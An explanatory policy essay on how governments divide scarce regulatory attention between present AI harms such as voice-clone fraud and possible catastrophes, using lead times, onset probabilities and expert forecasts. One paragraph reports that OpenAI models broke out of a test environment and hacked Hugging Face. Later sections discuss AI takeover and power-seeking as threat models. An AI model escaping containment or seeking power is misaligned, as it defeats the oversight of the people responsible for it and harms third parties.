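# Prioritizing AI risks that arrive at different times within one policy portfolio

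## Why regulators have to choose among AI risks

Prioritizing artificial intelligence (AI) risks means deciding how a government divides its limited staff, money, legislative time and political support among the harms AI causes now and those it may cause later. Some of these harms happen every day. Criminals clone voices to defraud families, and software that ranks job applicants can repeat the discrimination in the hiring records it learned from. Others are still possibilities, such as a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, or an AI system that permanently escapes human control. Experts disagree about whether such catastrophes will come in a year or two, in decades, or never.

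Suppose a government is planning its AI policy for one year. It has a hundred officials who understand AI, its parliament has time for one AI bill, and the minister can probably win one dispute with industry. The consumer ministry presents thousands of fraud complaints. The security service presents laboratory tests in which AI models gave instructions for making a pathogen, and judges that somebody may act on such instructions within a few years. The hundred officials cannot work full time on both problems. The complaints are much better evidence of harm than the tests, but the pathogen could do far more damage than the fraud.

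### The basic terms

This government has to divide its *regulatory attention*, which is the staff, expertise, legislative time, enforcement effort and political support it can spend on AI risks in a given period. In June 2026, for example, the science committee of the US House of Representatives spent time that it could not also spend on deepfakes on a bill to put the federal AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

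A *policy portfolio* is the whole set of measures that a government funds or enacts against several risks, judged together. The European Union's AI Act is close to a portfolio in a single statute. It requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It also requires the makers of the most advanced models to address loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

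A risk's *onset* is the date when it begins to cause serious harm. For election disinformation, that date has passed. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes how altered audio clips and automated accounts fed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. For an AI takeover, a planner can only assign probabilities to a range of years and to the possibility that it never happens.

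*Lead time* is the time between deciding on a measure and being protected by it. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its rules for standalone high-risk systems, which include hiring software, were postponed and will apply only from 2 December 2027. That is a lead time of forty months for protection against a harm that had already begun when lawmakers voted.

*Irreversibility* is how hard it is to undo a harm or a rule. A bank can reopen a loan application that an algorithm wrongly refused, but a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies.

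*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost a country $1 billion next year, while an AI-assisted attack on its power grid has a 2 percent chance of costing $50 billion. The expected losses are equal, since 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion, but progress against fraud is easier to measure. Fraud investigators can check every month whether losses are falling. If the risk of a grid attack stayed at 2 percent a year, the grid team could do its job badly for ten years and still have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no attack.

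### How little attention there is

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from the companies that build frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems), to evaluate those models, and to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people. Other counts are somewhat higher. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff and its AI safety unit over 40. Politis counts 71 people across two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the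 most advanced models, and expects about 40 more posts during 2027.

Even with those posts filled, the two units would have around 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Limits on staff and budget have already hampered enforcement of the Act, according to New York Times reporting based on more than 20 interviews and summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

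Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, is one of the best-funded bodies of its kind but has no regulatory power. It had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report. Its American counterpart, which the government has renamed twice, runs on about $10 million a year. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compares that with the $2.1 billion the US Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. In November the American centre lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

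A larger budget would help regulators only slowly, because staff are their scarcest resource. Job postings at the EU AI Office offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The British institute pays up to £145,000 for roles below its senior leaders.

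These figures leave out much of government. National authorities in the EU supervise many AI systems outside the AI Office's remit, and police forces, consumer regulators and equality bodies were dealing with fraud and discrimination long before anyone used AI for either. The shortage of staff is worst for work that requires someone who can examine a frontier model in depth. A government cannot fix that shortage by reassigning fraud investigators, and it would gain little by moving its few model testers to fraud complaints. Legislative time and political support are easier to move from one risk to another, so risks should compete for those first.

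### Do near and distant risks compete?

Many critics think regulators do have to choose, and that catastrophic risks have unfairly taken priority. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called on people to stop discussing AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a critical essay, quotes them as wanting "serious discussion about actual risks" instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee similarly judged fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, and it noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

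The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms holds only if attention is limited, such talk attracts more of it, and the extra attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. The staffing figures support the first condition, but they do not show that any officials or debate time were moved from discrimination to extinction.

The best-known reply from lawyers denies that extra effort on one AI risk must reduce effort on others. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, on the legal site Lawfare, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that serious AI harms, whether they arrive sooner or later, require oversight at the same stages, during design, training, deployment and later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Their main example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Red teams check whether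 a model produces toxic text today, and the same procedure shows how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Similarly, developers who are liable for driverless car crashes learn to test carefully before deploying a system in a new setting.

Tokson and colleagues also argue that once a statute exists, lawmakers can amend it for a new threat instead of starting again, and that fear of catastrophe can attract supporters who would never have campaigned about privacy or biased algorithms. They criticize industry executives who speak only of distant risks while fighting regulation today, arguing that these executives are playing down real dangers.

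This seems right about statutes but only half right about testers' time. The British institute's red team spent about six hours getting hacking tips out of a new ChatGPT model. The testers could not have used those same hours to check whether the model gives worse career advice to women, even if one law authorizes both tests. Tokson and colleagues also accept that many particular uses of AI need their own rules, and a rule about hiring software does not protect against a pathogen. Whoever divides the budget should count every risk a measure addresses, but many measures address only one.

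Ordinary risk management assumes that an organization faces different kinds of risk at once and must manage them together. A water company has to plan for both a burst main this week and an empty reservoir in 2050, and working on one is no reason to ignore the other. Its managers estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk, place the risks on a grid, and choose a response for each: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it (through insurance, for instance), or stop the activity that causes it. Effort should be proportionate to the risk, and the responses should fit together. On such a grid, biased decisions by public agencies would rank as high likelihood and moderate impact, and human extinction as low likelihood and extreme impact. Both may need treatment, but it is also legitimate to tolerate a risk for now if someone has assessed it and recorded the decision.

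The grid is useful because it makes people state what they disagree about. A critic who thinks extinction gets too much attention can argue that it is in the wrong place on the grid. But placing an event with no precedent is largely guesswork, and some critics refuse to score risks this way at all. They argue that choosing which dangers to score is itself political, that including extinction gives it credibility it has not earned, and that the people promoting it have their own interests. Scoring cannot resolve these objections. The grid also has a more basic problem for a government with a hundred officials, because it leaves out onset and lead time and doesn't show how to divide the officials between two cells marked "treat".

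Miles Brundage, who runs the AI auditing organization AVERI, argues in his early 2026 essay *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that it is too late for balanced coverage of AI risks. He says governments wasted 2025 and can now hope at best to remove 80 percent of the risk with 20 percent of the effort that would have been possible if the technology had moved more slowly and they had started earlier. He thinks that effort should go to preventing the very worst outcomes: an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by a rogue AI, and permanent worldwide totalitarianism.

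Brundage is unusually frank about what this leaves exposed. Governments will probably fail to prevent some or all of the following:

- an unjust economic transition that causes widespread suffering and suicides
- rampant addiction to AI and AI-related psychosis
- a rushed and badly planned overhaul of education
- AI-enabled terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions
- AI-backed totalitarian rule in a few countries for a few decades

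Some of the risks left aside would, if they happened, be the worst event in a country's modern history. The argument for leaving them aside is that there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies for every risk. Brundage would therefore have auditors examine a few dozen companies at most, for a narrow set of risks. Brundage agrees that the 70th most capable company may well be dangerous in a year or so, but is still concentrating on whether the 7th is managing its risks properly.

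The 80 and the 20 are an aspiration that Brundage says may not be achievable. An auditing organization also stands to gain from a plan built on audits, as Brundage more or less admits by inviting donations in the essay. The word *triage* raises a harder problem. Doctors in an emergency sort patients by how badly they are hurt and how much treatment would help, and may pass over someone they cannot save. Brundage makes a strong case that the worst outcomes are severe and urgent, but he says much less about how far another ten officials would reduce them, compared with what ten officials could achieve on AI addiction.

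Brundage and *Nature* each think the other's camp has distracted legislators from more important risks. Brundage argues that many of the AI laws US states passed in 2025 were either counterproductive or aimed at less urgent risks.

### What happens to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from the online panel Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

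Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts on one topic: existential risk, immediate risks, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that tone would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

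The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
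| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As intended, the headlines made readers think AI more capable of catastrophe. Six of the lower seven rows are positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from zero. All seven would be negative if the headlines had displaced concern about present harms. Participants rated immediate risks well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact, whichever headlines they had read.

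One result fits the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold (adjusted P = 0.051). They also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely, so their overall worry may not have changed much. The larger third study found no drop in impact, which is a stronger reason to discount the result. But half of the second study's participants were British and none of the third's were, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible.

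The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the data don't support a conclusion that strong. Participants read five headlines once, in 2024. They could also rate everything nine out of ten without giving anything up, whereas a legislature always has to make trade-offs.

### Why legislative time behaves differently

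Research on agenda-setting, the study of how problems come to occupy a government, explains why the public and a parliament can diverge. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner write that governments can handle many issues at once if specialized committees and agencies deal with them. An issue that needs the whole legislature or the head of government has to wait, because they can take up only a few things at a time. Their attention also shifts abruptly, so a problem can worsen for years before they take it up, then fill the agenda within weeks of a crisis.

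Public concern about fraud and about extinction can rise together, even when all the debating time goes to one of them. Agencies fall between these two cases because their units can work on different risks in parallel until they need the same expert. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, the survey experiments are evidence against the idea that concern about one risk distracts individuals from another, but they don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

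Loss of control recently jumped up the European agenda because of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By early October the German lawmaker Axel Voss was accusing the European Commission of failing to keep pace with AI. In the same interview, he complained that it had neglected liability for AI harms.

It is harder to say whether talk about catastrophe pushed other risks down the agenda. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which cover present harms such as unfair hiring, while its powers over frontier models took effect on schedule. That looks like the pattern critics describe, but the reasons on record are fears about competitiveness, according to the reporting that Uuk summarizes, and technical standards that were not ready, according to Lawfare. The legislative package that postponed the rules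 also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which is an immediate harm too. Counting committee hearings and staff hours before and after each surge of talk about catastrophe would be a much better test than the timetable or a survey.

### States with little capacity

Most governments have far fewer AI staff than the AI Office, which has 140. Iluobe and Selvan studied how African governments set priorities under much tighter limits. They hand-coded 35 speeches, press releases and statements made by ten states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They distinguish *proximate* safety (near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime) from *structural* safety (longer-term dangers, such as concentrated power, weakened democratic control and misaligned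 advanced systems).

All fourteen strategies scored high for emphasis on development. Only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, scored high on safety, and six scored low. When governments discussed risk, they focused almost entirely on proximate harms and largely omitted structural ones. Here near-term concerns displace long-term ones, the opposite of what *Nature*'s editors feared. Iluobe and Selvan give practical reasons for this focus. Disinformation and privacy violations fit existing regulations, have victims whom officials can identify, and create domestic pressure, and deepfakes often target the politicians themselves.

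The study measures what governments write and say, which can differ from what they do. A government's documents can also differ from each other. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its speeches scored low. The collection is small, and language and translation problems kept some material out.

One could defend these priorities for a government that is short of electricity and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan accept only part of that defense. They argue that many AI harms have already reached African countries and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now. Once a country has settled its infrastructure, standards and suppliers, it will find them hard to change, so delay is a problem even when the harm is distant. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* instead questions whether existential risk, as rich countries frame it,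 should rank first for people already living with the effects of disinformation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of what Iluobe and Selvan want on the agenda is dependence and concentrated power, and a government can address both without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

The two kinds of risk call for different responses from a small state. A national regulator can use its existing powers to act on election deepfakes, but it can do little alone about how an American or Chinese company trains a frontier model. Iluobe and Selvan accept that national governments cannot manage structural risks by themselves, and they propose that these governments take a larger part in writing the international rules. Only one African country currently belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. A ministry with five AI specialists might reasonably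 keep four on fraud, elections and data protection and send the fifth to the meetings where other governments set standards that the ministry will later have to accept.

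## Working out when each risk arrives and when action must begin

A grid of likelihood and impact leaves out timing. A planner can add it by writing a *timing profile* for each risk, which records when serious harm may start, how it would unfold, and how long protection would take to put in place.

The planner records the onset of each risk as a set of probabilities, such as "20 percent within three years, 50 percent within eight, otherwise later or never". Leaving out "never" would mean assuming that the harm will eventually happen. A survey of five-year probabilities, such as one Delphi study of AI experts, gives only one point in this distribution, and the planner has to estimate the rest.

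The profile must also include how fast harm grows after onset, which for advanced AI is a separate question from the date. In November 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, assessed how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A government that knows only the likely date cannot tell whether it would have years or months to react after that date.

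Some harms build up gradually, while others come all at once. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The Bank of Korea, which produced the figures, could not say how much of the fall AI caused. If AI did cause much of it, officials could watch the harm grow, and a late response would still help the next group of school leavers. By contrast, correcting a false claim about an election is useless once people have voted. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential vote, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and the platform removed it after people reported it.

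The last two entries are irreversibility, which determines how much it costs to be late, and lead time. Three rough profiles, filled in here only as illustrations, might look like this:

| | Voice-clone fraud | Fewer entry-level jobs | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Already here | Possibly under way | From 2027 to never |
| Speed of spread | Fast, since criminals copy what works | Slow, as firms change their hiring | Possibly very fast |
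| Pattern of harm | Builds up victim by victim | Builds up over years | Comes largely at once |
| Reversibility | Banks recover some of the money | Partial | None |
| Lead time | Months for a bank call-back rule | Years for new training routes | Years for an international agreement |

### The latest useful start

If a government starts work at time *s* and the lead time is *L*, protection begins at *s* + *L*. To be ready by the risk's onset, *T*, the government must start no later than *T* − *L*.

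A risk that arrives later can need action sooner if guarding against it takes longer. Suppose one risk will arrive in four years and a government needs six months to guard against it. Officials can wait three and a half years before starting. If another risk will arrive in seven years but takes eight years to guard against, they should have started last year.

For a harm that has already begun, the latest start date has passed, and every month of delay means another month of victims. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not automatically give present harms priority. Postponing a fraud measure by three months allows three more months of fraud, while the same delay in protecting against a sudden, irreversible harm could leave people with no protection when it comes.

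Since nobody knows *T*, the rule has to use probabilities. For example, protection against a hypothetical risk takes three years to put in place. The chance of onset is 20 percent within three years, 30 percent spread evenly over years three to eight (6 percentage points a year), and 50 percent later or never. If a government starts now, it has protection from year three and misses the 20 percent of cases in which the harm has already arrived. If it starts in two years, it has protection from year five and misses 20 + (2 × 6) = 32 percent.

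| Work starts | Protection begins | Chance that onset comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 3 | 20% |
| In one year | Year 4 | 26% |
| In two years | Year 5 | 32% |
| In five years | Year 8 | 50% |

The bottom row shows why the median forecast is a bad deadline. Half the probability lies before year eight, so a planner who treats year eight as the onset date and starts three years before it will be late half the time. The top row shows that even an immediate start misses one case in five, so the government also needs a cruder measure that it can use sooner, such as an emergency plan. Building capacity in advance can shorten the lead time, and cutting it by one year reduces the misses as much as starting one year earlier.

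The effect of the extra 12 percentage points depends on whether the harm comes all at once or builds up over time. If the event would destroy $50 billion at once, waiting two years adds 0.12 × $50 billion = $6 billion to the expected loss. The harm might instead run at $1 billion a year from onset until protection begins. If the first 20 percent of the probability is also spread evenly over its three years, a government that starts now should expect 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 years of unprotected harm, and one that waits two years should expect (0.2 × 3.5) + (0.12 × 1) = 0.82 years. Waiting then adds about half a billion dollars to the expected loss.

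These calculations assume that the measure works completely and takes effect on schedule, which is optimistic for most legislation. They also count the losses from waiting but not the value of anything the government might learn in the meantime.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

The best recent attempt to put timing into a priority grid is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the November report that Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. The report assumes that governance resources and public attention are limited, and it places situations on two dimensions. *Urgency* is higher when more harm is already occurring, when the harm spreads faster and when the window for effective intervention is shorter. *Potential consequences* depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last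 and whether it could be reversed. Together, the two dimensions give four typical situations.

| Situation | Priority | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, but each incident is fairly local | Rapid response | Platforms and institutions share reports, warn people at risk and help victims seek remedies |
| Wide consequences that build up slowly, with a long window | Long-term monitoring | Officials track effects by occupation and population group, then adjust training, job support and teaching |
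| Urgent, with wide consequences that are hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Developers test for dangerous abilities, then add safeguards, restrict use or postpone release, and keep a way to take over or roll back |
| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Routine management | Operators rely on quality checks, human review and user feedback, with periodic reassessment |

For advances that could lead to superintelligence, Qiao and colleagues extend the caution to research itself, until developers have established adequate safety and control.

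This is more useful than a grid whose cells all say "treat", because it assigns each situation a different kind of work. Qiao and colleagues place situations on it rather than whole categories of risk, and they expect those situations to move. A danger seen only in laboratory tests can become urgent once the ability behind it spreads, and better safeguards can return it to routine management.

The scheme still leaves out lead time, which is how long a response takes to put in place. It includes the window for intervention, but whether that window is long enough depends on the lead time. Suppose harm to young workers will become hard to repair in six years. The scheme would probably assign it to long-term monitoring, which is sensible if new training routes take two years to set up. But if they take seven, they would be late even if work began now, and monitoring first would delay them further.

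The grid also leaves out probability, so a disaster with a 30 percent chance and one with a 0.3 percent chance would land in the same cell if they had the same reach, permanence and window. Because urgency combines present harm with a closing window, a planner can't tell from an "urgent" rating whether people are suffering now or the last chance to prevent something is about to pass. Qiao and colleagues call their judgments qualitative and set no thresholds, so two ministries could reasonably put the same situation in different cells. Probabilities of onset and a lead time in months would give the ministries specific figures to debate.

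### Estimates for advanced AI

Arrival times are hardest to estimate for risks that depend on AI systems nobody has built yet. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, by Kanchwala, reports that in October 2026 Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years.

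In September, Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, is much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent. The disagreement is mainly about whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of computers, can keep the explosion going. Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety at the US government's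 AI safety institute, goes further. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

Part of the spread comes from differing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already AGI. Legg doubts that Astra meets even OpenAI's own definition, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several dates that people confuse, including when a system with certain abilities is developed, when it first affects the physical world, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when a takeover becomes visible. The third date is the right one for the latest-start rule, because a government that subtracts its lead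 time from the date of visible takeover may finish after it has lost the power to act.

Forecasts also change faster than legislation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that between January and April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace an AGI company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters now thought AI would probably reach that level during 2027. Mowshowitz puts the probability below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. The same essay advises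 making plans that would work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.

A law passed in December 2026 with the same forty-month lead time as the AI Act's rules on hiring software would start protecting people in April 2030, six months after Hassabis's window for AGI ends in October 2029. AGI might not cause serious harm at once, so the law could still be in time, but its drafters shouldn't count on that. Even Erdil, who is doubtful, puts the chance of the software-driven explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, and a measure that takes three years to work would be too late in those cases.

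### What past forecasts got wrong

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated its speed, and events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

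Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

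The track record looks different depending on which forecasts are counted. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described an explosive takeoff during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate later revised to about 75 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers only the most prominent public predictions. Five had come due by September, and four of those had failed, all because they were too early. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Someone who learned about AI from headlines could fairly conclude that forecasters exaggerate, although expert surveys suggest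 the opposite.

The record justifies moving some probability toward earlier dates when an estimate of technical ability comes from superforecasters or a broad survey of researchers. It is also a reason to distrust a plan that is safe only if the experts' median is right. In the invented example, moving every onset date one year earlier raises the misses from 20 to 26 percent for an immediate start, and from 32 to 38 percent for a start in two years. Waiting two years adds 12 percentage points in both cases, so a planner can sometimes decide when to start without knowing how much forecasters underestimate the pace of progress.

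Subtracting a few years from every estimate would be a mistake, though, because the misses shared a cause. In early 2025 forecasters did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many assumed a rate between the old and the new. The faster progress continued, so their predictions about both mathematics and programming were too slow. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. Shortening an updated forecast because the old ones were too slow would correct for the same error twice.

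Test scores measure a model's abilities, not the harm it causes. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. People may start using a model's dangerous ability within weeks of its appearance, or only years later, and a record of FrontierMath predictions doesn't help estimate that delay. The planner needs a separate estimate of the time between ability and harm.

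Forecasts are becoming easier to obtain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers have yet to establish how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how the winner would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Regulators most need conditional answers, because they want to know how likely an attack is with and without a proposed rule.

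### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Policy papers often label AI risks near-, medium- or long-term instead of specifying their timing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses labels from the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which class misinformation and cyberattacks as near-term, biological weapons as medium-term, and AGI as long-term. The labels help Abiri show that deregulation weakens security in every period, but they are a poor way to decide what to do first. Hassabis's range for the arrival of AGI begins in 2028, and cyberattacks will presumably still be a problem in 2040.

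When the ranges of possible dates overlap, even the order in which the risks arrive is uncertain. Suppose a "near-term" risk is equally likely to begin at any time between one and five years from now, and a "long-term" risk at any time between two and ten. If the two are independent, the long-term risk arrives first about 14 percent of the time. Suppose also that protection takes six months to prepare for the near-term risk and four years for the long-term one. The government can wait six months before starting on the near-term risk and still be ready for its earliest possible onset, but to be ready for the earliest onset of the long-term risk, it would have had to start two years ago.

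A list of measures, ordered by the latest date each can start, would be more useful than a list of risks, and the same risk can appear on it more than once. To counter voice-clone fraud, for example, a ministry might require banks to call customers back before large transfers, which could help within months. In the same week, it might begin the much slower job of changing how telephone networks verify callers.

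## Comparing documented harms with uncertain catastrophes

A planner who knows the latest start date for each measure still has to decide which measures are worth starting. That means comparing documented harms, such as voice-clone fraud, with harms that have not yet occurred, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

Planners can compare documented harms with uncertain catastrophes more easily by estimating how much harm each measure would prevent over the same few years. Suppose banks record $400 million a year in voice-clone losses, victims report about half of what they lose, and a call-back rule would stop 30 percent of the fraud. Actual losses are then about $800 million a year, and the rule would prevent about $240 million of them. Only the $400 million comes from records. The reporting rate and the 30 percent are judgments, though a trial at one bank could check the 30 percent within months.

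Evaluating a safeguard against AI-assisted pandemics takes more judgments than evaluating one against a documented harm, and there are fewer ways to check them. The planner has to estimate how likely someone is to attempt an attack, how much AI improves their chance of success, how many people the outbreak would kill, and how much the safeguard would reduce the danger. Planners can get some idea of how much AI would help from laboratory tests, and of how often people attempt attacks from past cases.

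Counting today's AI incidents does little to help estimate the risk of a future catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a reliable trend line, as analysts have tried to do for terrorist attacks. A trend line would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

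### Three meanings of "uncertain"

People call a harm uncertain when its probability is low but well established, when experts dispute its probability, or when nobody agrees on how it would happen.

Asteroid impacts have a low but well-established probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain how scientists estimate it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. A government can use the result directly in a cost-benefit calculation.

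Experts broadly agree on the steps by which engineered pathogens could cause disaster but dispute the probability. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3.3 percent by 2120. The median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from them at 0.01 percent by 2100, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the tournament's organizers. Existential catastrophe is a somewhat broader category than extinction, but that hardly accounts for a 330-fold difference.

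An AI takeover has no agreed model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into steps and gave each a probability, conditional on the earlier ones:

- developers can build and afford AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous by 2070 (65 percent)
- they have strong incentives to do so (80 percent)
- safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40 percent)
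- some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage (65 percent)

Multiplying these gives about 14 percent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the reasoning behind the last two steps. Power would help an AI achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that the AI would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Most people want money, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. If Thorstad persuades a reader to lower the last step to 1 percent, the product falls to 0.2 percent. Thorstad's evidence is not decisive either. It includes a language model's refusal, when asked, to infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do.

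A single percentage hides these differences. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, while extrapolating from the visible sides gives one in three. All three estimates are reasonable, and they differ because you don't know what is on the other sides.

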